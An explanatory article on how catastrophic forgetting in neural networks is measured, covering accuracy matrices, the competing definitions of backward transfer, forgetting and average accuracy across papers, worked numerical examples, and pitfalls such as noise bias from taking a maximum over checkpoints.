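# Measuring catastrophic forgetting: accuracy and forgetting scores, nearest-neighbour probes, and results from few runs

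## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is a test for it set up?

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of artificial neural networks to lose earlier abilities quickly and drastically when they train on something new. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training changes gradually until the outputs match the examples. The network uses the same weights for everything it does, so a change that reduces the error on new examples can increase it on old ones, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with avoiding this forgetting.

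Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and is then trained to tell cars from ships without seeing any more cats or dogs. To test for forgetting, researchers measure its accuracy on cat and dog pictures that were not used in training, both before and after it learns cars and ships. If its accuracy falls from 85% to 60%, and guessing would score 50%, the network has lost 25 of the 35 percentage points it had gained over guessing.

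### Where the term comes from

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. The network first trained on the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials and to 1% after ten. By the fifteenth trial, it got none of them right.

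The word "catastrophic" came from a comparison with people. In an older experiment that French describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs, but gradually. Researchers expected networks to forget something too. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), researchers in the 1980s had guessed that the forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. McCloskey and Cohen, and Roger Ratcliff a year later, showed that the changes do not cancel out in this way.

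Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Many studies therefore also train a network on all the data at once and use its score as an upper bound.

Catastrophic forgetting affects large language models as well as the small networks of 1989. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied it in models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters that continued training on new text. Their adjustment to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven set-ups where training was stable. Most of the standard tests still use pictures and much smaller networks.

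### Encoder, representation and head

An image classifier has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder, by far the larger part, turns an image (3,072 numbers for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image) into a vector called the representation, an ordered list of typically a few hundred numbers. The head, often just one layer of weights, uses that vector to compute a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score as the label. Output accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with its own head.

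Training on cars and ships changes the encoder and may change the head as well. Output accuracy on cats and dogs may then fall because the encoder no longer gives them distinguishable vectors, or because the vectors still differ but the head, tuned to an earlier version of the encoder, misclassifies them. The fall in accuracy alone is not enough to tell which happened.

### Task sequences and split datasets

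A test for forgetting needs a task sequence, which is an ordered list of T datasets that one network trains on one after another. Researchers usually make one by dividing the classes of an existing image dataset into tasks. CIFAR-10, described on Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has ten classes, such as cat and dog, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Split CIFAR-10 divides these classes into five tasks of two, so a cat-and-dog task would have 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images.

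CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with only 500 training images and 100 test images. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) splits the dataset into 20 tasks, each with five classes and 2,500 training images. *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Madaan, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) also uses five classes per task, chosen at random.

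However, papers use the name "Split CIFAR-100" for different splits, which may differ in difficulty. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, used ten tasks of ten classes. *Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development mechanism* (2026) reports results for both that split and one with twenty tasks of five classes. Scores were higher on twenty tasks, probably because choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among ten. DER++, a method that mixes stored old examples into the new training data, reached 84.20% on ten tasks and 86.60% on twenty.

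Split datasets are also artificial because the data change all at once, whereas outside the laboratory they often change gradually, or earlier kinds of data return. But measuring forgetting requires knowing when the network stopped learning one thing and began the next, and abrupt changes make that easy to identify.

### Which answers may the network choose from?

A test for forgetting must specify which labels the network can choose from. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, split into five tasks: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Suppose the network has trained on all five tasks and is then given an image of a 9. In task-aware evaluation, it is also given the information that the image belongs to the fifth task, so it only has to choose between 8 and 9. In task-agnostic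 evaluation, it must choose among all ten digits. Identifying the task can make the test much easier. The paper notes that if a task had just one class, identifying the task would reveal the answer.

How much the decision matters is clear from the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, who ran Split MNIST both ways:

| Training | Accuracy, choice of two digits | Accuracy, choice of ten digits |
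|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 84.32% | 19.89% |
| One task after another, with elastic weight consolidation | 99.06% | 20.64% |
| All tasks at once | 99.67% | 98.17% |

A network scores near 20% if it labels every image with one of the last two digits it trained on, because it then gets all of the fifth task right and all of the other four wrong. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, appears to nearly solve the problem in the left column but to achieve almost nothing in the right, so a forgetting result can't be interpreted without knowing which column it belongs to. The columns differ mainly in the final question, though in the two-digit version each task also had its own output units during training.

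Papers use different names for these two kinds of evaluation. Chaudhry and colleagues call task-aware evaluation "multi-head" and task-agnostic evaluation "single-head", while other papers speak of task-incremental and class-incremental learning. "Task-agnostic" can also mean that the network gets no task information during training, or that there are no separate tasks at all; here it refers only to which answers the network can choose from at test time. Some papers use both kinds of evaluation. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, give the network the task on Split MNIST but not on Split CIFAR-100, so any difference between their results on the two datasets partly reflects the change in evaluation. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) presents only task-aware results in its main text and reports that accuracy is typically much lower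 when the network isn't told the task.

### The accuracy matrix

Experimenters test the network after every task, because a single test at the end would not distinguish tasks it forgot from tasks it never learned properly. They record the results in a table, where a(k,j) is the accuracy on the test images of task j after the network has trained on tasks 1 through k. Each row corresponds to a point in training and each column to a task. The table below adds a third task to the cat-and-dog example, with invented percentages.

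| | Cats or dogs (j = 1) | Cars or ships (j = 2) | Birds or frogs (j = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| After task 2 | 60 | 95 | 49 |
| After task 3 | 64 | 81 | 92 |

The first row comes from a network that has trained only on cats and dogs. It scores well on them and near chance on the rest. The experimenters test it on everything again after the second task and after the third, which gives the other two rows.

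The diagonal (85, 95, 92) holds the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, and its mean is the learning accuracy. The last row (64, 81, 92) holds the accuracy on each task at the end of training, and its mean is the average accuracy that most papers report first. Forgetting shows up below the diagonal, where the network is tested on tasks it learned earlier. In the first column, accuracy on cats and dogs falls from 85 to 60 and then recovers slightly to 64. Every forgetting formula compares the entry at the bottom of a column with some earlier entry in the same column. The last task has no earlier entry to compare with, so forgetting scores for a sequence of T tasks average over the first T − 1.

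The upper triangle holds accuracies on tasks the network has not yet trained on. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the network on all T tasks after it learns each one, and use these entries to measure whether earlier learning helps with later tasks before the network trains on them. Chaudhry and colleagues define a(k,j) only for tasks the network has already trained on, which leaves the upper triangle empty. This difference does not affect measures of forgetting, which do not use the upper triangle.

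In Chaudhry and colleagues' version of task-agnostic evaluation, the network chooses among all the classes it has met so far. In the MNIST column for 0 and 1, the network therefore has two digits to choose from at the first entry and ten at the last. Some of the drop down that column would occur even if the network had forgotten nothing, because there are more wrong answers to choose from.

### Networks without a head

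So far every training image has come with a label. Self-supervised learning does without labels. In SimSiam, one of two such methods that Madaan and colleagues trained on task sequences, the computer makes two randomly altered copies of each image and adjusts the encoder so that the copies get similar representations. (An encoder could achieve this by giving every image the same vector; SimSiam's training rule includes a step that prevents it.)

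The result is an encoder with no head for naming classes. It turns each image into a vector, called a representation, rather than predicting a class, so nobody can measure its accuracy or fill in an accuracy matrix without adding a classifier. The usual solution is a probe, a simple classifier that works on the representations while the encoder's weights stay frozen, or unchanged. Madaan and colleagues used a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) probe, which labels a test image by a vote among the labelled images whose representations are closest to its own. They also used it on their supervised networks, so that both kinds of network were tested in the same way. In their accuracy matrix, a(k,j) is the accuracy of the probe.

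### Runs, seeds and the published number

A run is one complete training through the task sequence. Each run starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. With a different seed, the whole accuracy matrix comes out somewhat different.

The random seed can determine how classes are grouped into tasks, as well as how training proceeds. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, which used 20 seeds for Split MNIST and ten for Split CIFAR-100, each seed also gave a new random assignment of classes to tasks. In Split MNIST, one run might pair the digit 3 with 8 and another might pair it with 1. The spread between their runs therefore includes variation from the split as well as from training.

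*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as an expected value, the average increase in loss (a measure of error) on earlier tasks over all the training data that could have been drawn and all the random choices the algorithm could have made. Experiments can't measure this average directly, so experimenters estimate it from a finite set of test images and a handful of runs.

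Every published forgetting score depends on three choices: the formula, the classifier that produces the accuracies, and the runs included in the average. For example, Madaan and colleagues report a forgetting score of 14.26 percentage points for an ordinary supervised network on Split CIFAR-10 with no protection against forgetting. Their formula averages the drop on each earlier task from its best recorded accuracy to its final accuracy. They measured accuracy with a kNN probe instead of the network's own classification head, and averaged the score over three runs.

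## How are average accuracy and forgetting calculated?

Most papers reduce the accuracy matrix to at least two scores: how well the network does on all tasks at the end of training, and how much accuracy it has lost on the earlier tasks. The matrix below illustrates the standard formulas using three tasks and invented accuracies, written as fractions.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
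| After task 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After task 2 | 0.92 | 0.85 | |
| After task 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Accuracy on task 1 rises a little while the network learns task 2, which can happen when two tasks have something in common. It then drops to 0.80 during task 3. Accuracy on task 2 drops from 0.85 to 0.75.

### Average accuracy and backward transfer

When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato wrote in 2017, most papers on task sequences reported only the average performance across all tasks. They kept that number and added two measures of transfer, meaning the effect that learning one task has on performance at another. Their average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

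average accuracy = [a(T,1) + a(T,2) + … + a(T,T)] / T

For the matrix above, average accuracy is (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.88) / 3 = 0.81. Every task has the same weight, however many test images it has.

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. For each task except the last, take the accuracy at the end of training and subtract the accuracy just after the network learned that task. Then average the differences:

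backward transfer = the sum of [a(T,j) − a(j,j)] for j = 1 to T − 1, divided by T − 1

Tasks 1 and 2 both lost 0.10, so backward transfer is −0.10. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means later training improved the earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato saw such an improvement when they trained networks on twenty tasks made from MNIST, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Their method, which stores some old examples and corrects any weight change that would raise the error on them, reached a backward transfer of +0.05 after one pass through the data.

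### How the two scores are linked

Average accuracy and backward transfer both use the last row, so they are not independent. Each final accuracy is the accuracy just after learning plus whatever has changed since:

a(T,j) = a(j,j) + [a(T,j) − a(j,j)]

Add this up over all T tasks and divide by T. The left side becomes the average accuracy. The first term on the right becomes the learning accuracy, which is the mean of the diagonal. The changes add up to T − 1 times the backward transfer, because the last task has had no time to change and contributes zero. Therefore

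average accuracy = learning accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer

In the example, learning accuracy is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.88) / 3 = 0.877. Adding (2/3) × (−0.10) gives 0.877 − 0.067 = 0.81, the same average accuracy as before.

When a paper reports only the average accuracy and the backward transfer, readers can use this identity to calculate the learning accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report these two scores for an unprotected network on the rotated digits, trained with one, two or five passes through each task's data. The last column below is calculated from the identity with T = 20 and is accurate to about 0.01, because the published figures are rounded.

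| Passes per task | Average accuracy | Backward transfer | Learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.49 | −0.25 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.43 | −0.40 | 0.81 |

The network learned each task much better with five passes than with one, but then forgot far more of it. Average accuracy alone hides this difference and makes longer training look harmful from the start. With five passes, elastic weight consolidation ended at an average accuracy of 0.61 with a backward transfer of −0.11, which by the same calculation puts its learning accuracy at about 0.71. It forgot much less than the unprotected network, but its learning accuracy was about 0.10 lower.

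If two models have similar average accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato prefer the one with larger backward and forward transfer. The identity also casts some doubt on this advice, because at equal average accuracy, the model with larger backward transfer must have had lower learning accuracy. Suppose two networks both finish three tasks with an average accuracy of 0.81, but the first has a backward transfer of −0.10 and the second has 0. The first network's learning accuracy was 0.877, while the second's was only 0.81. The second may be the better choice if training is going to continue, since it may continue to forget little. If training stops there, the two are equally good on average.

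### The forgetting score

Chaudhry and colleagues compare the current accuracy on a task with the best accuracy the network has had on it, rather than with the accuracy just after learning. At the end of training, for each task j before the last:

forgetting of task j = the largest of a(j,j), a(j+1,j), …, a(T−1,j), minus a(T,j)

The forgetting score is the mean over those T − 1 tasks. It can also be computed partway through a sequence by replacing T with the number of tasks learned so far.

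In the example, the best past accuracy on task 1 is 0.92, so the drop is 0.12. Task 2 has only one past measurement, 0.85, so its drop is 0.10. The forgetting score is the mean of the two drops, 0.11. A positive score means forgetting, the reverse of the convention for backward transfer.

To justify the maximum, Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a first task on which accuracy goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over a sequence of four tasks. The final accuracy is 0.2 below the diagonal value and 0.3 below the best. They define forgetting as the gap between the most the network has learned about a task and what it retains now, so 0.3 is the right figure on that definition. They object that comparing with the diagonal gives 0.2 whatever happened in between. A network that went 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 would have the same backward transfer, although it never improved on its initial accuracy and so forgot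 less.

They also mention the diagonal or an average over past accuracies as alternatives to the maximum. With the average, the past accuracy on task 1 would be 0.91 and the forgetting score 0.105. The maximum of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

The forgetting score differs from backward transfer by exactly the amount that tasks improved after the network first learned them:

forgetting score = −(backward transfer) + mean rise from a(j,j) to the best past accuracy

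Accuracy on task 1 rose by 0.02 and accuracy on task 2 did not rise, so the mean rise is 0.01, and 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. If accuracy does not rise on any task after the network has learned it, the two scores are the same number with opposite signs.

There is a matching identity for average accuracy. Take the best past accuracy for each earlier task and the only available accuracy for the last one, and call their mean the peak accuracy. Then

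average accuracy = peak accuracy − ((T − 1)/T) × forgetting score

The example gives (0.92 + 0.85 + 0.88) / 3 = 0.883 for the peak, and 0.883 − 0.073 = 0.81.

A recent comparison of language models shows why this is worth calculating. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, tested seven training methods on the same model, T5-Large. One of their benchmarks is a sequence of 15 text classification tasks. The simplest method, SeqLoRA, trains one small set of added weights on each task in turn. O-LoRA tries to keep the weight changes for different tasks from interfering, by making them point in unrelated directions. In the first of two task orders the results were:

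| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting score | Peak accuracy, from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqLoRA | 34.5% | 44.9 points | 76% |
| O-LoRA | 65.3% | 3.4 points | 68% |

O-LoRA finished with much higher accuracy than the method with no protection against forgetting, because it kept almost everything it had learned. However, its best accuracy on each task was about eight points lower.

### Which past accuracies count?

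Papers take the maximum over different ranges of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Chaudhry and colleagues stop at the checkpoint before the current one, while Madaan and colleagues also include the final checkpoint. Both ranges give the same score if the network only gets worse at its old tasks, as in the worked matrix, where the score is 0.11. The scores can differ if the network improves on an old task.

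Suppose the final accuracy on task 1 had been 0.95 instead of 0.80. That is 0.03 above the earlier best of 0.92, so Chaudhry and colleagues' formula gives −0.03 for task 1. Averaging this with the drop of 0.10 on task 2 gives a forgetting score of 0.035. Madaan and colleagues' formula includes the final accuracy when taking the maximum, so it gives 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 for task 1 and a forgetting score of 0.05.

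When the range includes the final checkpoint, the forgetting score cannot be negative for any task or for the average. An improvement on one old task therefore cannot offset a loss on another, and a score of zero could mean either that every old task stayed at its best accuracy or that they all reached a new high at the end. To find out whether later training helped the earlier tasks, readers have to look at backward transfer or at the matrix itself.

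Definitions also differ in which checkpoint the maximum starts from. Chaudhry and colleagues take it from the first checkpoint, but their matrix is empty above the diagonal, so in practice it starts at a(j,j). Chen, Sun and colleagues state that starting point in their formula. Madaan and colleagues also start from the first checkpoint, but they measure accuracy with a kNN probe.

Taking the maximum can cause problems when accuracy is measured with a nearest-neighbour probe. A network's own head has not been trained on the classes in later tasks, so its early scores on them are low and don't affect the maximum. A probe has labelled examples of those classes to compare with, so it can do well on a task before the encoder has trained on it. The best accuracy in a column may therefore lie above the diagonal.

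For instance, suppose the numbers in the worked matrix came from a probe, and that its accuracy on task 2 was already 0.87 after task 1. Training on task 2 then took it to 0.85, and training on task 3 took it to 0.75. A maximum over all checkpoints gives a drop of 0.12 on task 2, where the diagonal gives 0.10. The extra 0.02 disappeared while the encoder was training on task 2 itself, and it's odd to call that forgetting task 2. The formula alone does not settle whether Madaan and colleagues' published scores contain such cases, since that depends on whether they ran the probe on tasks still to come. Starting the maximum at a(j,j) avoids the problem. (The earlier entries are still worth having: relative forgetting, which divides the drop on a task by the accuracy gained from training on it, needs them.)

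### Forward transfer and intransigence

Backward transfer and the forgetting score cover tasks the network has already learned. Two other scores cover tasks it is currently learning or has not yet learned.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer, the help that earlier training gives with a task still to come, uses the entries just above the diagonal. Let b(j) be the accuracy on task j of the untrained network, with its initial random weights. Then

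forward transfer = the sum of [a(j−1,j) − b(j)] for j = 2 to T, divided by T − 1

Forward transfer uses entries that the worked matrix leaves blank. Suppose they are a(1,2) = 0.55 and a(2,3) = 0.59, and that the untrained network scores 0.49 on task 2 and 0.51 on task 3. The gains are 0.06 and 0.08, so forward transfer, their average, is 0.07.

The score is informative only if the network can give sensible answers on a task before training on it. It can do so with the rotated digits, because every task has the same ten labels. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's CIFAR-100 experiments, each task has its own final layer, which is still untrained when the task begins, so accuracy should be near chance however good the encoder is. They say that one cannot expect much positive forward transfer when the network receives a task number but no description of the task.

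Chen, Sun and colleagues use almost the same formula in their survey but define b(j) as the performance of a model trained only on task j. If such models score 0.86 on task 2 and 0.90 on task 3, the differences are both −0.31, so forward transfer for the same network is −0.31 instead of +0.07. A positive score under this definition usually requires a network that has not trained on a task to outperform one that has. That is conceivable for a large language model that has already learned a good deal, but hardly for a small image classifier.

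Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, drop the baseline altogether. They freeze the encoder after each task and train a temporary linear head on a few labelled examples from the next task, between 5 and 100 per class. The accuracy of that head is their forward transfer. Their argument concerns papers that use learning accuracy for this purpose. Many methods avoid forgetting by restricting how the weights can change, so they may learn a new task badly even when the representation would suit it well. The temporary head is free of those restrictions. By this measure, methods that forgot less generally transferred better, whereas earlier studies had found a trade-off between the two. (They count Lopez-Paz and Ranzato among those who measure forward transfer after training on the new task, but the formula above uses the accuracy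 before it.)

Chaudhry and colleagues approach the question from the other side and measure how far a network fails to learn a new task. They call this intransigence. It requires a reference model, trained on the data of tasks 1 to k all at once and then tested on task k. Writing a*(k) for its accuracy,

intransigence on task k = a*(k) − a(k,k)

If the reference models reach 0.88 on task 2 and 0.90 on task 3, intransigence is 0.03 and 0.02 respectively. On task 1 it should be about zero, because both networks have trained on the same data. A negative value means the network learned the task better in sequence than the reference model did when trained on all the data together. Chaudhry and colleagues call this positive forward transfer, which gives that term another meaning.

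They introduced intransigence because a method can get a low forgetting score by barely changing the network. A stronger penalty on weight changes protects old tasks but makes new ones harder to learn. The results for elastic weight consolidation on the rotated digits fit this pattern, with less forgetting but lower learning accuracy than the unprotected network.

Intransigence fits into the identity as well. Learning accuracy is the mean reference accuracy minus the mean intransigence, so

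average accuracy = mean reference accuracy − mean intransigence + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer

With a reference accuracy of 0.90 on task 1, the three terms are 0.893, 0.017 and −0.067, which again give 0.81 up to rounding. About a fifth of the total shortfall of 0.083 is accuracy the network never reached, and the rest is accuracy it later lost. Calculating these terms can take a lot of computation, because each task needs its own reference model, trained on a larger dataset than the one before. Chaudhry and colleagues allow for an approximation where this takes too much computation.

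### Different formulas under the same name

A score's name is not a reliable guide to its formula. Backward transfer is probably the worst case.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, built a task sequence from photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The classes (computers, cameras, buses and so on) stay the same throughout, and each task covers a later period. They define backward transfer as the mean of all entries below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted. For the worked matrix that is (0.92 + 0.80 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.82, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula gives −0.10. The backward transfer of 76.5% they report for elastic weight consolidation is therefore the accuracy on past periods, and it almost equals the accuracy on the current one (76.6%). Under the older definition, the same figure would mean an enormous improvement on old tasks. Lin and colleagues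 say they left out the subtraction for simplicity and to match their forward transfer, which is the mean of the entries above the diagonal.

Other papers keep the subtraction but average over more of the matrix. Jing, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images*, found that a network forgot less when the old photographs it trained on again were ones that people find hard, rather than easy, to remember. They subtract each diagonal entry from every entry below it and take the mean. The worked matrix has three such differences, +0.02, −0.10 and −0.10, with a mean of −0.06. The small rise on task 1 after task 2, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula leaves out, partly offsets the later loss. The first task also has more weight than any other, since it supplies two of the three differences.

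Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reverse the sign in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, a paper on mixture-of-experts large language models, which pass each piece of text through only some of their many subnetworks. They subtract the final performance from the performance just after learning, so forgetting is positive. They also divide by the number of tasks instead of one fewer, although the last task always contributes zero. For the worked matrix, the result is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.067.

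Their results tables nevertheless use the ordinary sign, with higher values better, and report −11.2 for a standard mixture-of-experts model and −4.5 for their modified one. If those figures come from dividing by all eight tasks, the −11.2 would be −12.8 under Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition. Dividing by all the tasks halves the size of the score when there are two tasks but reduces it by only 5% when there are twenty.

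The definition of "forgetting" also varies. Jing and colleagues use it for the drop in accuracy on the first task alone, which is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 in the example. Their first task had five classes and each of the five later tasks added one, so this score leaves out half of the classes. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues define "average forgetting" as the average of the backward transfer scores calculated after each task from the second onwards. In the worked matrix, backward transfer is +0.02 after task 2 and −0.10 after task 3, so average forgetting is −0.04. A more negative score means more forgetting, which is the opposite of the convention in Chaudhry and colleagues' 2018 paper.

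Average accuracy has several versions. Lin and colleagues' "accuracy" is the mean of the diagonal and everything below it, which is 0.85 in the example. They also state that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's average accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, but the 2017 formula uses the mean of the last row. In the example, the diagonal mean is 0.877 and the last-row mean is 0.81. The diagonal mean doesn't reflect forgetting, because it only includes accuracy on each task immediately after training on that task.

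Some papers report an average over the whole of training next to the final one. *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies its method to a model already trained on images and text, and reports an accuracy on CIFAR-100 of 79.6% at the end of training and 85.2% averaged over the course of it. The second figure comes from a curve of accuracy on the classes seen so far. A rough equivalent for the worked matrix is to take the average accuracy after each task (0.90, then 0.885, then 0.81), which has a mean of 0.865. This kind of average tends to be higher than the final accuracy, because early on the network has few classes to tell apart and little to forget. It is useful for judging a system that people use while it is still learning, but it can't replace the final figure.

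The table collects the values that these definitions give for the one worked matrix.

| Name of the score | What it averages | Used by | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Last row | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | Diagonal and everything below it | Lin and colleagues | 0.85 |
| Average anytime accuracy | Average accuracy after each task (rough equivalent) | Yan and colleagues | 0.865 |
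| Backward transfer | Final accuracy minus diagonal, earlier tasks | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −0.10 |
| Backward transfer | Entries below the diagonal | Lin and colleagues | 0.82 |
| Backward transfer | Entries below the diagonal minus the diagonal, all stages | Jing and colleagues | −0.06 |
| Backward transfer | Diagonal minus final accuracy, all tasks | Chen, Huang and colleagues | 0.067 |
| Forgetting | Best past accuracy minus final accuracy, earlier tasks | Chaudhry and colleagues | 0.11 |
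| Forgetting | Drop on the first task (no average) | Jing and colleagues | 0.10 |
| Average forgetting | Backward transfer after each task from the second | Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | −0.04 |

If a paper doesn't print its formula, comparing its score with average accuracy minus learning accuracy can sometimes show which one it used. In the example, that difference is −0.067. A backward transfer of −0.10 is 3/2 times that, which fits division by T − 1, while a score of 0.067, positive or negative, points to division by T. A score close to the accuracies is almost certainly a plain average. The surest remedy is to publish the whole accuracy matrix, so that readers can calculate whichever score they need.

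## What do these scores miss or misstate?

Readers can use a complete accuracy matrix to work out which formula produced a score, but the score can still mislead because of faults in the formula or in the accuracies used to calculate it.

### A network that learns nothing forgets nothing

A forgetting score measures a drop in accuracy, so a network that never gained much accuracy has little to lose. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider the extreme case of a learner that never changes, which can't forget because it never learns.

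A method that restricts weight changes too tightly can come close to this. The table below compares two invented methods on three two-class tasks, where guessing scores 0.50.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy just after learning each task | 0.62, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 |
| Accuracy at the end | 0.61, 0.59, 0.61 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.94 |
| Forgetting score | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Learning accuracy | 0.61 | 0.94 |
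| Average accuracy | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Method A's forgetting score is a tenth of method B's, but method B's final accuracy is more than 0.20 higher on every task, including the ones it partly forgot.

Relative forgetting narrows the gap, but method A still looks better. If both networks started at 0.50, method A lost about 9% of what it had gained and method B about 23%. A forgetting score of either kind should therefore be reported with the learning accuracy.

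### The maximum turns noise into forgetting

Measured accuracy varies slightly between checkpoints even when the network is not getting better or worse at the task, because further training changes how it classifies some borderline images. Chaudhry and colleagues' forgetting score uses the highest earlier accuracy, so it favours checkpoints where this variation happened to raise the measurement.

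To see how large the effect is, suppose the true accuracy on a task stays constant at μ. The measured accuracy at checkpoint i is μ + e(i), where the errors e(i) are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Backward transfer subtracts one measured accuracy from another. Both have the mean μ, so its expected value is 0. With m past checkpoints, the forgetting term is

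max[e(1), …, e(m)] − e(final)

The final error averages zero, which leaves the expected value of the maximum. For two checkpoints this can be worked out by hand, since the larger of two numbers is their mean plus half the distance between them:

max[e(1), e(2)] = [e(1) + e(2)]/2 + |e(1) − e(2)|/2

The first part averages zero. The difference e(1) − e(2) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s√2. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ averages σ√(2/π), so half of |e(1) − e(2)| averages half of s√2 × √(2/π), which is s/√π, or about 0.56s.

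For more checkpoints, the expected maximum is s times the integral of x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) over all x, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. Numerical integration gives the values below. The last column applies to formulas that include the final checkpoint in the maximum, such as Madaan and colleagues' formula.

| Past checkpoints | Expected backward transfer | Expected forgetting | Expected forgetting, final checkpoint included |
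|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.56s |
| 2 | 0 | 0.56s | 0.85s |
| 5 | 0 | 1.16s | 1.27s |
| 10 | 0 | 1.54s | 1.59s |

Early tasks have more past checkpoints than late ones. If a model has forgotten nothing but its accuracy typically fluctuates by s, the expected forgetting score under Chaudhry and colleagues' formula, averaged over all tasks before the last, is 0.61s for a sequence of five tasks, 1.01s for ten and 1.38s for twenty. With fluctuations of two percentage points, a ten-task sequence will therefore show about two points of forgetting.

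Real checkpoints don't fully meet these assumptions. Neighbouring checkpoints probably have similar errors, which makes the bias smaller. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the figures are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The bias is also smaller when true accuracy falls by much more than s from one checkpoint to the next, because the first measurement is then nearly always the highest. The bias therefore matters most for methods that forget little, and it can change their ranking if one method's accuracy fluctuates more than another's.

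Averaging the forgetting score over more runs does not remove the bias from taking a maximum, because every run has it. Averaging the accuracy matrices before taking the maximum reduces the bias by a factor of √R for R independent runs, if the runs use the same tasks in the same order. The simplest check is to report backward transfer as well. A gap between the two scores means either that old tasks improved before declining or that noise raised the maximum.

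### Gains on some questions hide losses on others

Each entry in the accuracy matrix is an average over test items. If a network starts getting 100 items wrong that it used to get right, and gets 100 others right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same. This may not matter much for pictures of cats, where one test image is much like another, but it matters more for factual knowledge, because remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

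Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare answers item by item. They studied post-training, the further training that turns a model trained on general text into, for example, an assistant or a programming model. Their forgetting is the share of all items that went from right to wrong, and their backward transfer is the share that went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the second share minus the first. (This gives "backward transfer" yet another meaning, since it now counts only the gains.)

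Most of their tests are multiple-choice, so some of the changes are luck. A model may guess correctly before the extra training and incorrectly after it without having lost any knowledge. Their correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy a gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the items right by luck. They estimate the losses due to chance as

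chance losses = [(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

and subtract this from the observed losses, setting any negative result to zero.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and no item goes from wrong to right, so the observed losses are 10% of the items. Before training, 20% of the answers were wrong, so 20%/3 = 6.7% were right by luck. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after training gives chance losses of 2%, so the adjusted forgetting is 8%. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for the same fall in accuracy, which does not follow from their formula.

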